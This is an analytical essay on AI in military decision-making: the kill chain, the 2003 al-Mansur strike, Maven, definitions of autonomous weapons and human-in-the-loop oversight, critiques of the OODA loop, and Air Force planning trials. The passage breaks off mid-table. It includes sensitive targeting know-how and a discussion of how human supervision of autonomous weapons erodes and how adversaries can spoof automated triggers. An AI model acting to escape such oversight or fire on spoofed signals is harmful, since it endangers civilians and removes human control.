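# Decision speed in military AI: tempo, the OODA loop, machine-versus-machine conflict and the limits of command

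## The steps between seeing a target and striking it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to shorten the time between detecting something and acting on it. Software picks vehicles out of drone video, merges reports from different sensors and ranks the aircraft that could make an attack. In some weapons it also steers the last part of the flight or chooses the target. These tools speed up the decision cycle, which the American fighter pilot John Boyd described as a repeating loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act (OODA). When the cycle ends in an attack, the military calls its steps the kill chain.

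The American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) traces the list to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, who predicted that it would become possible to find and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. Speed soon became the measure of success. Benitez (2017) writes in *It's About Time* that General John Jumper set a goal of hitting newly spotted targets in under ten minutes. Many airmen thought this absurd, and joked that hitting one in an hour took skill and in half an hour also took luck.

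### One strike, step by step

On 7 April 2003, in the third week of the US-led invasion of Iraq, an American B-1 bomber destroyed a house in the al-Mansur district of Baghdad. US intelligence believed Saddam Hussein was meeting his aides, and perhaps his sons, there. The strike came fourteen years before the Pentagon's main AI programme, so it shows how people got from seeing a target to striking it without its help.

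*Finding* a target means detecting something that might be worth attacking. Commanders set priorities in advance, and intelligence staff point their sensors accordingly. In al-Mansur, the detection reportedly came from an intercepted call on a Thuraya satellite phone, according to Human Rights Watch, which investigated the air war in Iraq later that year. An informant reportedly backed it up.

Analysts *fix* the target by confirming what it is and locating it precisely enough to hit, then *track* it by keeping sensors on it until the weapon arrives. The al-Mansur strike already had problems at this stage. A Thuraya phone gave its position only to within a hundred metres, an area of about 31,400 square metres, while the bombs had a published accuracy of thirteen metres. Human Rights Watch also pointed out that US intelligence was following phones rather than people.

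One of the steps is itself called *target*. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* assigns it to the combat operations division, the part of an air headquarters that runs the current day's flying. Its staff choose the effect they want and a weapon to produce it. They check the list of places that forces may not strike and the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fire), estimate the harm to civilians, match an available aircraft to the job and get approval. This can be the longest step because it has so many requirements. A Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that, for the al-Mansur strike, there was too little time to estimate civilian harm adequately.

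The aircrew *engage*. The B-1 had just refuelled in the air when a control aircraft called with what its crew described as "the big one", as Elliott reported in *B-1 crew describes taking out 'The Big One'*. Four people then had to locate the target, check the enemy's air defences, plan a way out, select weapons and enter coordinates. They dropped four 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs that bury themselves before exploding, which limits the spread of fragments. In Scoop's *DoD News Briefing 405th Air Expeditionary Wing*, a transcript of the crew's account, the weapons officer says the bombs hit the target 12 minutes after the crew received the coordinates.

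Last, intelligence staff *assess* what the attack achieved. After a strike aimed at Saddam Hussein, Major General Stanley McChrystal told reporters that the military had hit the intended spot but did not know for certain who had been in the building. The strike had killed about eighteen civilians, and Saddam Hussein had survived.

McChrystal put the whole sequence at 45 minutes. Benitez's clock times (a sighting at about 2 p.m., a rerouted bomber at 2:48, a crater by 3) put it closer to an hour. The crew's 12 minutes were a fifth to a quarter of the total, so a faster bomber would have saved little. Staff spent most of the time interpreting the report, checking it and passing it up for a decision, and they hurried these tasks. The bombs hit where the planners had sent them, so the strike failed because of the information the staff worked from.

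The last step, damage assessment, also failed. A senior official at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, told Human Rights Watch that the process was "broken" and could not keep up with the battlefield. American aircraft flew fifty such strikes against Iraqi leaders and killed none of the intended targets. Better assessment might have stopped the strikes much earlier. If a force speeds up the first five steps but not the sixth, it can repeat its mistakes faster than it discovers them.

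Still, 45 minutes was very quick by older standards. CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'* reports that in the Second World War, collecting images and assembling a file on a target could take weeks or months. Speed matters when targets can move. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove off. By the time American radar had located a launcher, it could be miles away, so even a correct decision to strike was useless if it came an hour late.

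### Where AI enters

The most prominent example in 2026 is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system works, and its functions match the six steps fairly closely.

Image recognition helps with the first three steps. Computer-vision models scan live drone and satellite video and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and analysts then confirm or reject the label. The models are useful because drones can record far more video than people can watch, as they did in Iraq and Afghanistan. Data fusion helps with fixing and tracking. In 2024, Central Command's installation combined 179 data sources on one map. Analysts had previously moved between disconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts from one to another.

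Option generation is part of the target step. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for a given strike, and the user can compare their time to strike, distance and fuel. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can suggest courses of action, which are candidate plans for a commander to choose from.

The fourth use, terminal guidance, happens inside the weapon during the engage step. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, human operators selected targets on Russian airfields, but the drones could correct their own flight and continue to impact after losing the radio link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

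The best-known figure for how much this saves comes from a 2024 study by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. *Building the Tech Coalition* found that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's cell for urgent targets with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. This compares an exercise with a war, and it measures savings in staff rather than time. CSIS claims that Maven can also speed up targeting decisions with no loss of rigour, but gives no error rate to support this. It also credits the system with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran.

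### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system, which sorts information and proposes options while a person makes the decision. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon, by contrast, as a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). This definition depends on the operator's role rather than the sophistication of the software, so a simple machine can meet it. According to Just Security, the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and attacks enemy radars, arguably already did.

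The two are easy to conflate because the same image-recognition model could be used in either. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object to conflating such systems because a criticism of one kind often doesn't apply to another. For example, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, is an obvious worry when an analyst is confirming yellow boxes. When a weapon selects and attacks targets on its own, nobody is checking at the moment of attack, so the worry must instead be about whoever tested the weapon and launched it.

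People usually describe the human role by its place in a "loop". With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each action. The Altius, a drone made by the American defence company Anduril, can reportedly recognise and track targets by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on whether to attack. With a human *on* the loop, the machine proceeds unless a person stops it. Anduril has also marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop. With a human *out* of the loop, no person can approve or stop the action in time. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U, an attack drone that appeared in February 2025, finds, selects and strikes targets with no operator involved.

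The Altius shows that the human role depends on procedure as well as engineering. The role also depends on time, because a supervisor who can stop a weapon has to notice what it is doing, work out whether it is wrong and intervene before it acts. A supervisor may manage this comfortably with one drone and one slow target but not at all with thirty drones and a target that appears for four seconds, even though both cases formally count as having a human on the loop.

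Even when a person genuinely approves a strike, the situation can change before the weapon arrives. The Pentagon classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. A person approved the attack, but based on information that is now out of date, and the Pentagon's definition leaves it unclear whether the drones may hunt individual tanks across the area.

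American rules do not require a human in the loop either. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, noted that the phrase appears nowhere in Pentagon policy. The Pentagon instead requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level varies with the weapon, the setting and the time available.

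### Levels of war and their clocks

Military writers distinguish three levels of war. The tactical level is the single fight, such as one crew attacking one building. At the operational level, commanders arrange many fights into a campaign across a region, over days or weeks. The strategic level covers the purpose of the war and the decisions to start and end it.

Saving time at one level of war may bring no benefit at the next. The al-Mansur strike was a tactical triumph, and the military praised its speed. At the operational level, it was one of fifty failures in a campaign against Iraq's leaders. It is hard to see any strategic effect, since Baghdad fell two days later with Saddam Hussein still alive.

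Routine planning can also cancel out the time saved in identifying a target. Most air attacks go through the air tasking order, a daily schedule of missions that staff normally spend 72 to 96 hours preparing, with about five such orders at various stages at once. If software identifies a bridge in two seconds instead of two hours, but the bridge then waits for the order covering the day after tomorrow, the strike happens no sooner. Faster identification leads to an earlier strike only if staff treat the bridge as a dynamic target, one they attack outside the day's plan, and they may have to divert an aircraft from another task to do so.

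Strategic decisions can also be made quickly under pressure. The 2003 war opened with an unplanned attempt to kill Saddam Hussein. *The Baghdad Strikes*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how planners in Qatar had only a few hours left before dawn and took 15 minutes to answer that two F-117 stealth aircraft could probably make it in time.

| Activity | Typical or recorded time | Source |
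|---|---|---|
| Sifting intelligence data with AI tools, by Central Command's own account | Seconds, where some processes took hours or days | CNA |
| Defending against a cruise missile at about the speed of sound, first seen 10 miles away | About 1 minute (arithmetic from 200 miles in 20 minutes) | Benitez |
| Attacking a fleeting target outside the day's plan | Minutes, where the target demands it | U.S. Air Force |
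| Staff planning: judging whether an unplanned strike is feasible | 15 minutes | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Opening a war early to catch an enemy leader | A few hours | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Preparing one day's air tasking order | 72 to 96 hours | U.S. Air Force |

Automated trading on financial markets, a common comparison for machines that react to other machines, runs in microseconds to milliseconds, faster than anything in the table. Many political decisions about force take days. Software cannot shorten a weapon's flight time. In the cruise-missile row, the attacker's missile takes 20 minutes to fly 200 miles. If the target moves during the flight, a quick decision to launch may not help unless the missile can take new instructions on the way.

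On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems across the American forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he told troops, as The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Three claims about such forces need separate evidence. The first is that faster decisions change tempo, the speed and rhythm of a force's operations relative to the enemy's, rather than only saving minutes on single strikes. The second is that when automated systems fight or react to each other, the contest becomes unpredictable, even if each system works as designed. The third is that commanders cannot keep up with forces that act this fast. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*,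 the goal for Maven is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, which works out to 3.6 seconds each.

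## The OODA loop and whether the faster side wins

John Boyd's loop began with the question of why American F-86 pilots in the Korean War shot down more MiG-15s than they lost F-86s, even though the Soviet-built MiG could climb faster and fly higher. Boyd, who had flown the F-86 in Korea, credited its bubble canopy, which let the pilot see more, and its hydraulic controls, which let him switch between manoeuvres more quickly. After a few switches, the MiG pilot was reacting to a position the F-86 had already left. American pilots were also better trained on average, so the comparison can't show how much quick switching contributed.

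Boyd's essay *Destruction and Creation* (1976) is about how people form ideas and get stuck with them, and it doesn't describe the OODA loop. Boyd argued that any mental picture of the world eventually stops fitting, and that people who keep refining it using only its own ideas make the mismatch worse. He thought they had to break the picture into pieces and build a new one, using pieces from elsewhere. His later example was a snowmobile, which someone could invent by combining skis, an outboard motor, a bicycle's handlebars and a toy tank's treads. He supported the argument with Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the second law of thermodynamics. Those results concern mathematics and physics and prove very little about a military headquarters, but the advice is sensible without them.

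*Patterns of Conflict*, a long briefing that Boyd revised for years, combined the two lines of thought. Its best-known version dates from 1986. Boyd studied centuries of battles and concluded that the winners often acted too quickly or irregularly for the losers to follow. He advised commanders to get "inside" the enemy's loop.

### The full diagram

Most people know the loop as four boxes in a circle. Boyd drew a more complicated version in his last briefing, *The Essence of Winning and Losing* (1995). In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) calls the circle the "simple" loop and Boyd's drawing the "real" one.

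Orientation, the continuous interpretation of events, is the centre of Boyd's actual loop. He listed what goes into it: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and the analysis and synthesis that combine them. A tank commander who sees dust on the horizon may take it for an enemy column or his own returning scouts, depending on his training, what happened yesterday and the message he received a minute ago. In Boyd's labels, his decision to move is a hypothesis and the movement is a test. Both decision and action feed back into observation, so the commander learns whether he was right.

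Two more arrows leave orientation in Boyd's diagram, and he labelled both "implicit guidance and control". One skips the decision box and goes straight to action, as when a shell lands nearby and a trained driver reverses without weighing alternatives. The other goes back to observation, as when a commander who expects an attack from the north watches the north. Boyd wrote that "orientation shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act".

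In Boyd's scheme, the fastest people often act without making an explicit decision because they already share an understanding of the situation, so a tool that shortens the decision step saves them no time. Orientation also directs observation, so a wrong understanding can reinforce itself. For example, planners who expect to find Saddam Hussein will tend to interpret an intercepted phone call as evidence that he is there.

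### Getting inside the enemy's loop

Getting inside an opponent's loop means changing the situation before he has finished responding to the last change. Suppose Red needs 30 minutes to see a move, interpret it and respond, while its opponent, Blue, makes a new move every 10 minutes. By the time Red responds to one move, Blue has made three more. Red's troops attack a hill that Blue has left, and their reports puzzle Red's commanders because they fit neither the old picture of the battle nor the new one. Boyd expected this confusion to build until the commanders stopped trusting their own picture and either froze or lashed out.

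This works only if Blue's moves change something that matters to Red. If Blue repeats the same attack every ten minutes, Red's half-hour-old picture is still correct, and Red has time to prepare for the next one. A slow but surprising move can do more damage than several quick, predictable ones.

### The argument for AI

The case for using AI to speed up command often comes down to three lines:

1. The side that completes its decision cycle faster wins.
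2. AI lets a force complete its cycle faster.
3. So AI gives a force the advantage.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion holds only against an enemy who hasn't sped up just as much. Supporters also tend to put the first premise more carefully. Michael Raska, a specialist in military change at a Singapore university, writes in RSIS's *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025) that the side cycling "faster and more effectively" is more likely to succeed. That claim is easier to accept, but it doesn't help a commander who has to choose between speed and effectiveness.

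*Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (Daniels, 2021) gives several reasons why the faster side may not win. The enemy may make decisions differently. An insurgent group that plans one bombing a month has no rapid cycle to disrupt, so shortening one's own cycle by minutes does little against it. Timing and the quality of the decision may also matter more than speed. Soldiers lying in ambush, for example, gain nothing by firing before the enemy column arrives. Daniels also warns that a force can run through its loop so quickly that it loses track of what the enemy is doing.

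He also doubts that the loop applies beyond one pilot fighting another. An army runs thousands of loops at different speeds, and the output of one is the input of the next. If a scout's report is wrong, a headquarters that acts on it within seconds spreads the mistake before anybody can correct it. This seems his best objection, because the pilot in Boyd's original case did all four steps himself and never had to wait for anyone.

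Boyd's defenders reply that such critics have attacked a simple version of the loop. Johnson cites Frans Osinga's *Science, Strategy and War*, a detailed study of Boyd's ideas. Osinga reads the loop as mainly about how commanders and organisations adapt when circumstances surprise them, and speed is only part of that. If he is right, the first premise isn't Boyd's view.

This defence makes Boyd's theory hard to test. His defenders reject the version that anyone could test by timing each side's decisions, which is that the faster side wins. They argue instead that the side that adapts better wins, but people usually judge which side adapted better by looking at which side won, so this claim is close to true by definition. Johnson, who is sympathetic to Boyd, concedes that the loop struggles to meet the usual scientific standards of falsifiability and empirical support, and he treats it as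 a helpful analogy.

### Can software orient?

AI clearly speeds up some steps of the OODA loop. Raska gives the example of Ukraine, where AI flags targets within seconds in drone footage that people might need hours to sift. He argues that AI already helps with every phase of the loop, and he counts merging sensor data into one picture as orientation. He expects "adaptive orientation" over the next two decades, in which software learns the enemy's tactics and adjusts as they change.

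If machines could provide adaptive orientation, that would answer most of the critics, but this is still a forecast, and the Ukrainian example is about observation. Johnson thinks machines can't provide it. He says automation works well when information is good and the judgments are fairly predictable, but in war commanders have poor information about opponents who react. He concludes that AI makes human judgment more important, and that restricting AI to tactical decisions won't contain its effects, since small actions can have strategic consequences.

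Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for both merging reports on a map and working out what they mean and whether the enemy wanted you to receive them. Software does the first well, but the second is harder. At al-Mansur, merging the intercepted call with the informant's report faster would have led to the same wrong conclusion sooner.

Daniels also raised technical doubts in 2021, writing that image recognition fails outside the conditions it was trained for and can't infer an object's purpose from its shape. The second claim is now largely out of date, since current AI models can often explain what an object in a photograph is for. His warning about the volume of information is less dated. Tools that find more information can give commanders more to sort through, which speeds up observation but slows down orientation.

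### From loop to "predict-act"

White (2026), deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the US Army War College, argues in *Untying the OODA Loop* that AI is replacing the loop. He describes three stages.

Software first merges observation and orientation into "recognition". The F-35 fighter, for example, combines its radar, cameras and data links into one picture on the pilot's visor. Recognition then becomes anticipation, as when software uses past movements and terrain to forecast, days ahead, where an enemy will set up defences. At the last stage, anticipation and decision merge into prediction. The system calculates one likely outcome, attaches a confidence score and acts automatically if the score passes a threshold that a person set beforehand, so nobody decides at the moment of action. White calls this "predict-act" and compares it to an arrow because it lacks the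 feedback that lets a loop correct itself.

He thinks urgency is driving armed forces towards predict-act, which worries him. A system can predict what will happen without understanding why. An enemy who learns what triggers the system can feed it false signals and provoke a response that suits the enemy. A high confidence threshold offers limited protection. If a system acted on 1,000 predictions an hour, each with a well-calibrated confidence of 95%, about 50 would be wrong. Deception would also make the confidence scores unreliable.

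Some of White's examples support his argument better than others. One is Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. It has been in service since about 1980, so it is weak evidence of a new trend. Its radar also tracks the gun's bullets and corrects the aim, which makes it a very fast loop rather than an arrow. Confidence scores deserve much more trust for a missile in flight, which has to obey physics, than for an enemy choosing where to dig in, who can change his mind.

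One reader objected beneath the article that White had relied on the simple version of Boyd's loop. In the full diagram, orientation is always active, so it can't merge with observation to make a quicker first step. The reader argued that what White calls recognition is better-organised observation, which may bypass orientation rather than speed it up. White had also cited the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that experienced leaders recognise a pattern and act without comparing options. The reader replied that Klein's experts also notice when something they expected is missing, imagine how an action might fail and work out what is causing what. Pattern-matching software might lack these other abilities.

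The confidence score depends on training data, labels and assumptions about the enemy that people settled months or years earlier. On this view, predict-act does involve orientation, but the developers did it before the war, and the enemy has had time to change since. This objection matters little against a missile ten seconds away, where there is hardly anything to interpret, but it matters a great deal against an opponent who is trying to deceive.

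### Why acting on old information can hurt

Prediction is attractive because information is always slightly out of date by the time anyone acts on it. A small model shows how much damage this delay can do.

Suppose a gun crew's shells land 100 metres beyond the target. After each round an observer reports the miss, and the crew corrects its aim by *k* times that distance. If the current miss is *e*, the next one is *e* − *ke*, or (1 − *k*)*e*. The miss shrinks towards zero as long as *k* is between 0 and 2. With *k* = 1.2, the crew overcorrects by a fifth each time, but its shells still land closer to the target with each round.

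Now the crew fires faster, so that the latest report hasn't arrived when it adjusts its aim. It has to use the report from one round earlier:

next miss = current miss − *k* × previous miss

The miss now shrinks toward zero only if *k* is between 0 and 1. With *k* = 1.2, the point of impact swings back and forth across the target, and the swings grow by about 10% a round (the growth factor is the square root of *k*). The table gives both cases in metres, with negative numbers for shells that fall short. In the delayed case, the round before round 0 also landed 100 metres long.

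| Round | Correcting the current miss | Correcting the miss of one round earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −20 | −20 |
| 2 | 4 | −140 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −116 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 191 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 129 |
| 7 | 0.0 | −101 |
| 8 | 0.0 | −255 |

The two crews have the same gun and follow the same rule, and only the age of their information differs. When a crew fires faster, its reports lag by more rounds. *k* must stay below about 0.62 if the reports lag by two rounds, and below about 0.45 if they lag by three.

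The crew can fix this by slowing down. If it waits for each report before firing again, it fires four rounds in the time the hasty crew fires eight, and it ends up missing by 16 centimetres instead of 255 metres. It could also keep firing quickly but make smaller corrections.

A gun crew that remembers the corrections it has already made can predict where its next shell will land without waiting for a report. This predict-act approach works as long as the target stays still or moves in a regular way, but if the target dodges, the crew has to go back to guessing.

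In this model, Boyd's advice to get inside the enemy's loop means making the enemy's information so out of date that his corrections hurt him. A force that acts faster without observing faster creates the same problem for itself.

### Decision cycles as coupled oscillators

The gun crew's target doesn't fight back, but researchers at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group have modelled two sides that each try to stay ahead of the other. They adapted the Kuramoto model, which scientists use to study how separate rhythms synchronise, such as the clapping of people in an audience.

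In Kalloniatis and Zuparic (2015), in *Fixed points and stability in the two-network frustrated Kuramoto model*, each decision-maker is a point moving round a circle. One full turn is one decision cycle, and the point's angle, or phase, is its current place in the cycle. A member *i* of the Blue force moves at this speed:

dβᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + σ Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(βⱼ − βᵢ) + ζ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ sin(ρⱼ + φ − βᵢ)

Here βᵢ is the member's phase and ωᵢ is how fast he would work if left alone. The middle term pulls him into step with his colleagues. Bᵢⱼ is 1 if he is linked to colleague *j* and 0 otherwise, and σ is the strength of those links. In the last term, which covers the enemy, ρⱼ is the phase of Red member *j*, Mᵢⱼ records who faces whom, ζ is how strongly opponents respond to each other, and φ is the lead Blue wants. A Blue member who is less than φ ahead of his opponent speeds up, and one who is slightly more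 than φ ahead slows down. Red follows a matching equation.

A side leads in phase when it is further along in the cycle than its opponent. If the four steps take equal time, a side with a quarter-cycle lead is deciding while the other is still orienting. When the two sides lock together, they cycle at the same rate and one stays a constant distance ahead, so a side can be ahead without being faster. A side gains nothing by lapping the enemy, because it is then no longer responding to him.

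Kalloniatis and Zuparic ran the model with 21 members on each side. Blue was a hierarchy with strong ties, and Red was a random network with loose ones. Sixteen pairs of opponents faced each other. Red's members were naturally about 10% faster, but Red wasn't trying to get ahead. The researchers then increased the lead Blue was seeking.

Blue did best when it aimed for a lead of 0.82π, about 41% of a cycle, but its actual lead was only about a sixth of a cycle. When it aimed for more, its actual lead shrank. At 0.95π, nearly half a cycle, the two sides could no longer stay locked in phase. Blue slipped behind Red, drifted through a full cycle, locked briefly and slipped again.

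The reason is easier to see with the members of each side averaged together. With the study's numbers, Blue's actual lead α changes at this rate:

dα/dt = −0.048 + 0.61 cos(φ/2) sin(φ/2 − α)

The −0.048 is Blue's natural slowness. The other term pulls the lead towards φ/2, half the lead Blue wants, because Red is pulling towards being level. The pull's strength depends on cos(φ/2), which falls to zero as φ approaches half a cycle. Half a cycle ahead and half a cycle behind are the same point on a circle, so a pull towards that point has no clear direction. At φ = 0.95π the pull is too weak to make up for Blue's slower members, and Blue can no longer hold its lead.

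This result depends partly on the choice of a sine function, and a different function would move the breaking point. The model also did not include combat. According to *Mathematical modelling of decision cycles in a competitive environment with neutral parties* (2022), earlier work of this kind treated decision cycles separately from the purpose of the decisions.

Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling*, added combat. They used Frederick Lanchester's equations from 1916, in which each side loses troops at a rate equal to the enemy's numbers times the enemy's effectiveness. They made Blue's effectiveness depend on its weapons, its cohesion and its lead:

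effectiveness = weapons × cohesion × (1 + sin α)/2

Cohesion runs from 0, when the members are scattered round the circle, to 1, when they are perfectly in step. The last factor is 0.5 when the two sides are level, 1 when Blue is a quarter-cycle ahead and 0 when it is a quarter-cycle behind. Under this formula, the one-sixth lead from the earlier study would make Blue more than eleven times as effective as an equally armed and equally cohesive Red. The researchers assumed this advantage and did not derive it from battles.

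Trying harder to get ahead can lose the fight. In one run of Ahern and colleagues' model, two equal forces of 2,100 each, Red and Blue, sought a quarter-cycle lead. Neither could keep it, so they took turns in front. Red won because its faster members put it slightly ahead at the start. This partly supports the simple view that speed wins, since a side with an early lead can do damage that the other never makes up. The researchers then changed one rule, so that a side taking losses paid more attention to staying ahead of the enemy. With this change, Red's members concentrated so much on Blue that they fell out of step with each other, and Red's effectiveness collapsed.

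A side that seeks too large a lead over its opponent can also fall behind a third party. In *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators*, Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues (2020) added a neutral population, Green, which doesn't try to get ahead of anyone, and compared it to Afghan society between NATO forces and the Taliban. When Blue sought a lead over Red of close to half a cycle, it sometimes got far ahead of Red but fell behind Green. Zuparic and colleagues consider this a risk of a greedy strategy, though they add that Blue might let Green lead on purpose to win its trust. Blue led both, with Green still ahead of Red, only in a very narrow range of settings.

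The researchers call the networks caricatures and chose the numbers to illustrate how the model behaves, so a commander can't use them to decide how large a lead to seek. The equation still suggests a practical problem with adding AI to only part of a force. Software that speeds up one member's work raises that member's natural speed ω, and members with very different speeds need stronger ties to stay in step. An intelligence cell that finishes in seconds can get ahead of planners who still need three days, and the force loses cohesion unless the cell waits or the planners speed up too.

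## How much faster decisions speed up an operation

### Tempo, speed and haste

The US Army manual ADP 3-90 defines tempo as the speed and rhythm of operations over time with respect to the enemy, a definition that appears in The Company Leader's *Understanding the Tempo of Reconnaissance* (2019). The Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* describes tempo more simply as speed over time, meaning the ability to act quickly again and again. It adds that no force can keep up a high speed indefinitely, so combat tends to alternate between fast and slow periods.

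Speed, by contrast, can describe a single action. An artillery battery is fast if it hits a target four minutes after a scout reports it. But if the battery then needs six hours to move, restock and receive another target, its tempo is low, and an enemy who recovers from each strike in one hour has five undisturbed hours before the next. Keeping the initiative does not always mean moving fast. The Army's reconnaissance doctrine recognises a "stealthy and deliberate" tempo as well as a rapid and forceful one, because scouts who rush may give away the attack behind them.

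Haste means saving time by dropping work that the result depends on. In the al-Mansur strike of 2003, staff had too little time to estimate civilian harm adequately, so the kill chain was shorter but worse. Measuring time alone doesn't distinguish speed from haste, so any claim about faster decisions also needs a measure of their quality.

*Speed of Relevance and Tempo in Multi-Domain Operations* (2026), from the NATO-affiliated command and control centre C2COE, treats speed as a matter for the sensor and the shooter, and tempo as a matter for the operational and strategic levels. It argues that making the decision itself faster changes nothing at the operational level. That goes too far, since a corps commander who takes two days to choose a plan holds up everyone below him. But a tool that finishes its own step sooner raises tempo only if the force also takes its next action sooner.

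### The Air Force's three trials

The most detailed public figures on AI and planning speed come from three trials that the US Air Force held in Las Vegas in 2025, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software developers had about two weeks to write planning tools. Battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, worked on simulated problems with and without the tools. The Air Force also judged the answers and announced the results, so all the figures are its own.

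DASH-1, in April, involved American and Canadian battle managers and five teams of developers, four of them from companies. The task was to work out which actions towards something on the battlefield, from attack to rescue or resupply, were possible, permitted and desirable. According to an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), average decision time fell sevenfold. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people working alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same rate of errors. The battle managers worked unaided first and then faced similar scenarios with the software, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

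DASH-2, held in July, focused on choosing the best available weapon for a target already identified. Six companies and one Air Force team took part. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people did. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

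Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, gave reporters a more modest comparison. People produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the AI produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from this that the AI was 400 times faster. That figure compares the rates at which they produced options, which were 75 a minute for the AI and one every five minutes and 20 seconds for people. The time taken fell by a factor of 120, from 960 seconds to eight. The rest of the difference comes from the AI producing ten options instead of three. A commander will carry out only one option, so the extra ones help only if they include a better plan than the commander would otherwise have had.

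Some of the ten wouldn't have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that relied on an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. According to the official account, the software was about as accurate as people, and one adjustment would have raised a tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts could be right, since people also make bad plans. But if a tool with 70% validity produced 6,000 solutions, about 1,800 would be wrong, and it takes an expert to spot a mistake about sensors and clouds. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks.

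In DASH-3, held in September, American, Canadian and British participants had to produce fuller plans. The problems ranged from routine ones, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged, to stranger ones, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes, and that the judges considered 48% of their options viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97%.

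The 97% is the result for the best of several tools, and the Air Force compared it with typical human performance. Henley gives no average for the machines. The Air Force also described the machines as "up to 90% faster", which would normally mean they took about two minutes rather than less than one.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most of the participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. They received about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing material and had an hour to solve the problems under deliberately stressful conditions. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. An experienced staff doing familiar work would probably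 score better than 48%. But in real wars, tired people also face problems they haven't trained for, and the software had the advantage of retaining the whole briefing.

The 97% tool's time also left out work done by the company behind it, which had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written instructions into a form its software could use. In a war, somebody would have to keep doing this as the data changed. The organisers also added weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, because their simulation couldn't fully include it. This leaves some doubt about whether the developers had solved the problem Claude described after DASH-2.

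The trials are good evidence that software can draft plans for a well-specified problem in seconds. None of the published results includes the time for a complete decision cycle, from first detection to the effect of the attack. In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* explains that Maven's AI tools likewise help with particular targeting tasks rather than the whole process.

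### The effect on the whole cycle

Computer engineers have a formula for what happens when one part of a process gets faster and the rest doesn't. They call it Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the total time that the improved step used to take, and *s* is how many times faster that step has become.

Suppose a headquarters has a 60-minute decision cycle. Planning takes 16 minutes, and the staff spend the other 44 confirming the report, clearing the attack, briefing the crew and getting the weapon to the target. The planning share *p* is 16/60, or 0.267. If software cuts planning to eight seconds, as in DASH-2, then *s* is 120. The formula gives an overall speedup of 1/(0.733 + 0.002), or 1.36, so the cycle takes about 44 minutes. The table shows variations, including the effect of adding time for people to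 check the software's options.

| Change to the 60-minute cycle | New length | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Planning 7 times faster | 46 min 17 s | 1.30 |
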